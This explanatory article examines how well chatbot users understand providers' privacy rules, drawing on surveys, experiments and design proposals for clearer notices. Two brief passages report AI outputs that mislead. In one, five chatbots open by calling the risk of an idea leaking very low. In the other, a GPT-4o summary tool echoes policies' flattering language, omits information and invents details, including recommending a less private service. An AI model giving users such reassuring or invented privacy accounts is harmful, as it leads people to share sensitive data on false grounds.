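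Christakis and Swire point out that providers also reduce their legal risk when they can't read chats. Recent lawsuits against chatbot companies depend largely on what the company knew or should have known, and a company without access to chats knows less. Christakis and Swire suggest judging providers by how they design their refusals and classifiers. This is workable because outsiders can send test prompts to these chatbots as easily as to any other. A regulator could require a provider to pass such tests before launch and after each major update.

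They also argue that police have many other sources of evidence, such as location records, device data and cloud backups. That is convincing for the inheritance fraud, since the victims have the letters and a bank has a record of the payments, but less convincing for somebody who plans an attack alone and tells only a chatbot. OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting. In a sealed system, the model might have refused to discuss the violence, but no employee could have considered calling the police.

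These cases are a poor reason to keep every question about ferritin or a divorce readable by the operator, because reading such chats prevents very little harm. The argument for monitoring is stronger for models that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A provider could reasonably offer sealed chats with a less capable model, which would be enough to explain a blood test, and require monitoring for its most capable one. Christakis regards Incognito Chat as a vindication of the "Sealed Mode" he had proposed for sensitive subjects.

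## What users understand about these rules

WhatsApp's Incognito Chat protects only people who know to choose it, and most other protections also require the user to know a rule or find a setting. Studies since 2023 suggest that many people misunderstand what happens when they delete a chat or opt out of training, and that few change the settings.

The studies measure four different things: whether users worry about privacy, whether they have heard of the training opt-out, whether they understand what it does, and whether they use it. Someone can worry about privacy without knowing any of the rules, know the opt-out exists but be wrong about what it does, or understand it perfectly and never use it. Researchers can discover a misunderstanding only by asking a question that has a right answer.

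### What people say they know

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Some thought ChatGPT worked like a search engine, so they didn't expect a model to learn something from one person's chat and repeat it to another. This view is now partly accurate, because many chatbots search the web before answering, but it still leaves out training. Fourteen of the 19 didn't know about the privacy controls ChatGPT offered at the time.

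Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. The sample closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. Among the 906 regular users whose answers were analysed, 54% didn't know that providers could use their chats to improve a model, and another 10.5% didn't believe that providers did so. Only 14% knew that they could opt out, while more than three quarters weren't sure.

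Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) found more awareness in *Hoovered up as a data point*. They surveyed 211 UK residents who used a chatbot at least monthly, and didn't mention privacy when recruiting them. Before taking the survey, 76% had heard that companies train models on chats, and 29% knew about the opt-out.

The two surveys' results probably differ because of how the questions were asked. Malki and colleagues described a practice in a sentence and asked participants whether they had heard of it, and people can easily say yes to a description they have just read. Malki and colleagues also suspect that many participants took "training" to mean ordinary product improvement.

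Many people had not thought about who else might see their chats. When Malki and colleagues described a company's staff reading someone's chat history, 91% thought it possible, but only 40% had heard of it before. The figures were 93% and 46% for police using chats as evidence, and 89% and 25% for a browser extension that leaks prompts. People who agree that something is possible when a researcher mentions it may never have considered it while using a chatbot.

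DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) gives similar figures for the United States. The company questioned 1,944 adults in June 2026, and 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that courts or police could subpoena chats, and 43% knew none of six facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats.

DuckDuckGo offers a rival chatbot service, Duck.ai, and recommends it at the end of the article, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people are badly informed. It did publish its method, which has weaknesses. The sample came from an online panel and included people who don't use AI. The company set quotas for age, gender and region but didn't weight the results.

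Two of its six "facts" are also debatable. One is that free accounts often have weaker privacy than paid ones, but an individual who pays for ChatGPT or Gemini isn't exempt from default training. Another is that law enforcement can subpoena chats, although large American providers generally insist on a warrant for the text. Somebody who knew the rules well might have hesitated over both. (Academic studies can have commercial ties too. One of Malki's four co-authors works for Google.)

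### Answers that researchers could check

Malki and colleagues also tested whether people understood three common settings. They drew screens for an invented chatbot, modelled on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and asked what would happen if a user opted out of training. Of the participants, 54% correctly answered that the company would stop using the user's data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought opting out would also remove what the model had learned. The remaining 10% thought the company would keep training on the user's data anyway.

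Participants had to pick one of these three answers, so some were probably guessing. If their guesses were spread evenly, at most 30% of participants guessed, because only 10% picked the least popular answer. At least 26% would then have really believed that opting out works retroactively. Someone who believes this may type a sensitive question first and opt out later, when it is too late to help.

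The researchers then asked when various things would happen after a user pressed "Delete all chats". Of the respondents, 76% said the history would be permanently deleted immediately, 12% said within days, and 5% said never. The fictional company had no stated deadline, so no answer was strictly right or wrong, but real providers give themselves weeks to delete chats.

Respondents were more divided on whether deleting chats would also remove what the model had learned from them. While 43% said this would happen immediately or within days, 47% said it would never happen, which is the best answer for a model that has finished training.

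The table sets these and other beliefs against the actual rules.

| Belief | Share who held it | Measured by | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting chats erases them at once | 76% | Malki and colleagues | Providers can take 30 days or more, and some copies last for years |
| Deleting chats removes what the model learned from them | 53%, counting any date | Malki and colleagues | A finished model keeps it |
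| Opting out removes what the model has learned | 36% | Malki and colleagues | Opting out affects only later training |
| Providers don't use chats to improve models | 10.5% | Grosse and Ebert | The large providers do by default on consumer accounts |
| A provider's staff couldn't read a chat | 9% | Malki and colleagues | Staff and contractors read some chats |
| Opting out of training stops storage | Not measured | – | The provider still stores the chat |
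| A temporary chat is not stored | Not measured | – | ChatGPT keeps it for up to 30 days and Gemini for about two months |
| Paying keeps chats out of training | Not measured | – | Usually true of business accounts, but not of individual ChatGPT or Gemini plans |
| Chats are confidential like a doctor's visit | Not measured | – | A doctor's duty of confidentiality doesn't normally apply, and courts can order disclosure |

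All the figures come from British volunteers on one recruitment website, and about 70% of each sample had a degree. The general public may know less, since people in Malki's sample who had left education after secondary school were less likely to have heard of model training.

There are hints that people hold the last two beliefs. One of Zhang's interviewees thought OpenAI shouldn't train on their chats "because I paid for my ChatGPT". But this is an opinion about what the company should do, and the interviewee already knew about the privacy controls.

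*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which many users believed that laws such as HIPAA protected their chats. HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers and companies that work for them, so it doesn't normally cover a consumer chatbot.

The most important missing figure is how many users misunderstand whether temporary chats are stored. People choose that mode when they want privacy for a particular question, so a mistake about storage affects the chats they most want to keep private.

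### Worry is not knowledge

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026) reports that 71% thought wider use of AI would make their information less secure, and only 3% thought it would make it more secure. These answers show how people feel about AI and their data, but the question was about AI in general, so they don't show whether people know how long ChatGPT keeps a deleted chat.

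Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for emails and social media posts but a smaller one than for phone calls and text messages. Their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100.

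These users were sceptical, which fits the actual rules better than confidence would have. But the survey didn't ask them what the rules were. People can doubt that chats stay private because they have read about human review, or because they distrust all websites.

Tran and colleagues also asked what people would trade for a chatbot subscription worth $200 a month. On the same scale, willingness to give access averaged 25 for email, 27 for their device, 37 for search history and 61 for chat history. The paper's abstract mentions only the refusals, but the exception for chat history is interesting because it is the one item on the list that the chatbot's provider usually has already. Answers varied widely, so many people would have refused access to that too.

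The main experiment tested what makes sharing acceptable by asking each participant to judge 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations with another organisation. Seven details varied at random, including the recipient, its country, its purpose and whether it had asked for consent. This is a standard way to study "contextual integrity", the theory that people judge a flow of information by whether it suits the setting it came from. For example, patients accept that a doctor will pass their test results to a specialist, but not to their employer.

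Tran and colleagues found no detectable difference in how appropriate users rated sharing with a hospital or an insurance company, though the theory would predict that the recipient matters a great deal. They also found none between using the data to improve the product and using it to personalise advertisements. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points out of 100, compared with asking for consent first. Telling users without asking them scored almost the same as asking. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the chats lowered it by about 1.

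Tran and colleagues conclude that people care more about procedure than about who receives the data. That may be right, since scenarios scored only 38 on average and participants seem to have disliked nearly all of them. But participants read 30 almost identical paragraphs and may have started skimming, and even the largest effect was small. It would be risky for a provider to infer from these results that its users are indifferent to advertising.

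Among the same users, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their finances. Ive and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, call this kind of mismatch the "privacy paradox". It needn't involve any misunderstanding, since the woman with the blood test might know exactly what OpenAI stores and decide that an answer about her ferritin is worth sharing her results.

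Some surveys measure what people think the rules should be. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45% said that chatbot companies should never store health information. This is evidence that the current rules are unpopular, but it gives little indication of whether people know them.

### What a model can work out from ordinary remarks

Many users protect their privacy by leaving sensitive information out of their prompts. In Malki's survey, 27% had removed sensitive information from a prompt. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 37% of people who used chatbots outside work said they never typed anything sensitive. Another 26% typed sensitive details and never edited them. One of Malki's participants felt that chatbots "can't threaten your privacy" as long as users keep personal things to themselves.

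To do this well, a person has to recognise which details are revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested that skill in 240 American adults in June and July 2025. Each participant read four short texts resembling online comments. From each text, a language model could infer one fact about the writer, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight such facts.

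On average, participants spotted the right fact in 48% of cases. Location was the easiest, at 67%, and occupation the hardest, at 21%. Choosing at random among all five ratings would have produced 40%, because two of them counted as a yes. Avoiding the middle rating and choosing at random between "likely" and "unlikely" would have produced 50%. Participants therefore did slightly better or slightly worse than chance, depending on the comparison. They were better at ruling out facts that a model couldn't infer.

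The researchers then told participants the fact and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. Participants' rewrites succeeded in only 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT, given the same instructions, and 24% at best for Rescriber, a tool that removes names and other identifiers.

When people rewrote texts to hide personal details from a language model, they often changed the wording but left the clue. One text began "MBA felt right", which reveals the writer's education. A participant who replaced "MBA" with "Getting my degree" hid the qualification, while another who cut a different word did not. A third participant changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", and the model still identified the writer as a taxi driver. Replacing a specific detail with a general one worked more often than rephrasing. The researchers chose the 124 rewrites they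 compared to include many successes, so each method would succeed less often in general.

This study tested people's answers about what models can do, not about providers' rules. A user could know every retention period and still not notice that calling herself "the only vet in the village" identifies her. The texts were also artificial and about other people. Users may be more careful when writing about themselves, or less careful during a conversation, when nobody has warned them to look for clues.

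### Why few people opt out

Only 15 of Malki's 211 participants (7%) had opted out of training. Of the other 196, 150 were unaware of the opt-out setting, which seems to be the main reason so few had used it.

But awareness alone wouldn't have persuaded most of them to opt out. Sixty-one people knew about the setting, and at least 46 of them, or three quarters, had left training on. (The paper gives 41, which must be a slip, because only 15 people had opted out in total.) If everybody had known about the setting and used it at the same rate, about 25% would have opted out. That estimate is probably too high, because people who dislike training are more likely to have looked for a way to stop it.

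Some people don't mind companies training models on their chats. When Malki and colleagues described this practice to survey respondents, 74% were slightly concerned or not concerned at all, the lowest level of concern about any of the ten practices and risks in the survey. Respondents were far more concerned about targeted health advertising and leaked databases. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% were uncomfortable with AI companies training on their chats. The two surveys differed in their samples, countries and questions, and DuckDuckGo's article presents the 58% as people's reaction once they learn about the practice. These results don't justify treating everyone who leaves the training setting on as either willing or deceived.

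Default settings certainly contribute. An opt-in default would have kept the chats of all 150 unaware people out of training without their having to learn anything. Until April 2024, turning off training in ChatGPT's settings also turned off chat history, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models. Some of Zhang's interviewees had left training on because they wanted to keep their history. The alternative was an opt-out form that OpenAI linked to only from an FAQ page. Google also tied training to chat history in Gemini until November 2026.

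Resignation is harder to measure. Of the 151 people who gave usable answers to Malki's open questions, 14 expressed cynicism or distrust. One wrote that even people who avoid chatbots are "still hoovered up as a data point". The 10% who thought opting out would change nothing had little reason to try it. But distrust made other participants more careful about what they typed.

### Why people misread the settings

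Default settings and resignation explain why people do nothing, but not why a third of users think opting out applies retroactively or why three quarters expect instant deletion.

The labels are the most likely cause of the deletion mistake. Malki's participants assumed that a button marked "Delete all chats" would delete all their chats. In an ordinary app, the chats disappear from the screen immediately, and nothing on the screen mentions the provider's copy. Kwesi and colleagues examined 87 chatbot apps and sorted their controls into nine types, including "Anonymous Chat", which they define as control over whether a conversation is saved to the account's history. This label is worse, because a chat that is missing from the history can still carry the user's name.

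No study has yet shown different labels to different users of a chatbot and compared their answers, but there is good evidence from web browsers. In *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), Wu and colleagues showed each of 460 people one of 13 explanations of private browsing, 12 from real browsers and one control, then asked them to predict what would happen in 20 situations. The browsers' explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions, such as the idea that private browsing stops websites from tracking people, and some explanations made certain mistakes more common. Users of a chatbot that adopts the word "incognito" may make the same mistakes.

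King and colleagues found that all six American developers they studied scattered their rules across several documents. This matters mainly to people who try to look up a rule. About 24% of participants in a study by Malki and colleagues said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy, but people may exaggerate this or count a short help page. The paper cites another UK study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked on the policy. Putting every rule on one page would help journalists, regulators and careful users, but most people would never open it.

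The conversational form affects what people disclose more than it affects what they believe about deletion. Kwesi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people revealed more about sensitive subjects to a chatbot that shared things about "itself". In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. Only two of Malki's participants mentioned being caught off guard by a humanlike conversation, though people may not notice when this happens.

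A chatbot's friendly tone may also encourage users to compare it with a doctor. Christakis asked five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would leak to other users. All five began by calling the risk very low or extremely low, which would reassure a user who stopped reading there. They then recommended precautions such as disguising the idea or using a local model.

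### Tests of clearer explanations

Software can make a privacy policy easier to read. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) presents a browser extension that sends a website's policy to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asks it to score the policy on several criteria. The user sees a green, yellow or red smiley and can click on it to open a summary, then a chat for asking questions.

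Twenty-two people in Leipzig and Chemnitz, all of whom rarely or never read privacy policies, tried the tool. They looked up a news site and PayPal, compared four online bookshops, and then explored websites they chose themselves. All said that the simpler language improved their understanding, and several wanted to keep using the tool.

The study by Freiberger and colleagues doesn't establish that participants understood the policies better, because it had no comparison group and didn't test their knowledge before and after they used the tool. A clear but inaccurate summary would also have left people feeling better informed. The researchers checked the tool's 368 chat answers and found problems in 60 (16%). Twelve answers repeated a policy's flattering language, another twelve left out relevant information, and five contained made-up information, including a recommendation for a service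 with weaker privacy.

The tool would be less useful for chatbots because it reads a site's privacy policy but not the help pages or the user's settings.

Privacy explanations can also appear inside the chat. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a panel with a tool for anonymising prompts, answers to common questions, and shortcuts to the chatbot's privacy controls. Participants answered questions about privacy, did some tasks without the panel and similar tasks with it, then answered the original questions again at least a week later. The delay is useful because people can repeat a notice right after reading it and forget it within days.

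However, everyone used the panel in the second session, so practice could explain part of any improvement. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes the same order of sessions with computer science students at an American university, who probably understand chatbots better than most people. Researchers could balance the effect of practice by giving half the participants the panel first, but separate groups would be better because those participants might remember the panel's advice in the session without it.

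Users' requests are often simple. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports interviews about chatbots that respond with empathy. About half of the participants wanted to know who could access their information and conversations, and one wanted somebody independent to check that companies deleted chats when they promised to. Malki's participants asked for shorter information, settings that are easier to find, and warnings before they send something sensitive.

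The control that reassures people most may not protect them best. Kwesi and colleagues surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant read descriptions of four controls and rated how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot and their sense of protection. The option to delete conversations or the whole account had the largest positive effect. Local processing and the training opt-out had less effect, partly because people found them hard to understand.

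Yet local processing keeps a chat from the provider far better than deletion does. A company that wanted to appear to protect privacy could therefore gain more from a prominent delete button than from a stronger protection that needs explaining. Users may be more confused about these controls than the study by Kwesi and colleagues suggests, because it excluded anyone who failed at least two of the four checks on what the controls did. Those checks came straight after the descriptions of the controls, so they tested attention more than prior knowledge.

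### How a provider could test a notice

A provider could find out whether its users understand a notice for very little money. It already runs experiments on the wording of buttons, and it could use the same method here. It would show one randomly chosen group the current notice and another group a new one, and then ask about particular situations. For ChatGPT's rules, the questions might be:

- You close a temporary chat on 1 March. Could OpenAI still have it on 20 March? (Yes)
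- You turn off training on 1 March. Does that remove a February chat from a model that has already learned from it? (No)
- You turn off training. Could an employee still read a later chat? (Yes)
- Does OpenAI give advertisers your conversations? (No)

The last question is there because its correct answer is reassuring. Without it, a notice that only frightened people into expecting the worst would score as well as one that informed them. Each question also needs a "not sure" option so that the provider can separate people who are guessing from people who are confidently wrong. Malki's question about opting out lacked this option.

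The groups don't have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two notices at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who answer correctly with each notice. If 50% answer correctly with the current notice and the provider hopes for 60% with the new one, it needs about 385 people in each group. That total of 770 is a small fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

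The provider should recruit people who resemble its users, including teenagers where it allows them and people without degrees. It should show them the notice as the app would, when they are trying to start a task, because people who have agreed to take part in a privacy study read more carefully. It should repeat the questions a week later with new details. If most people still think a temporary chat leaves no copy, the provider needs to change the label, for instance to "Hidden from history, deleted within 30 days".

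Besides testing whether people understand the rules, the provider could ask each person whether she wants the company to train on her chats, and compare her answer with the training setting in her account. If many people who object still have training on, the provider should change the default or the screen, even if those people answered every question about the rules correctly.
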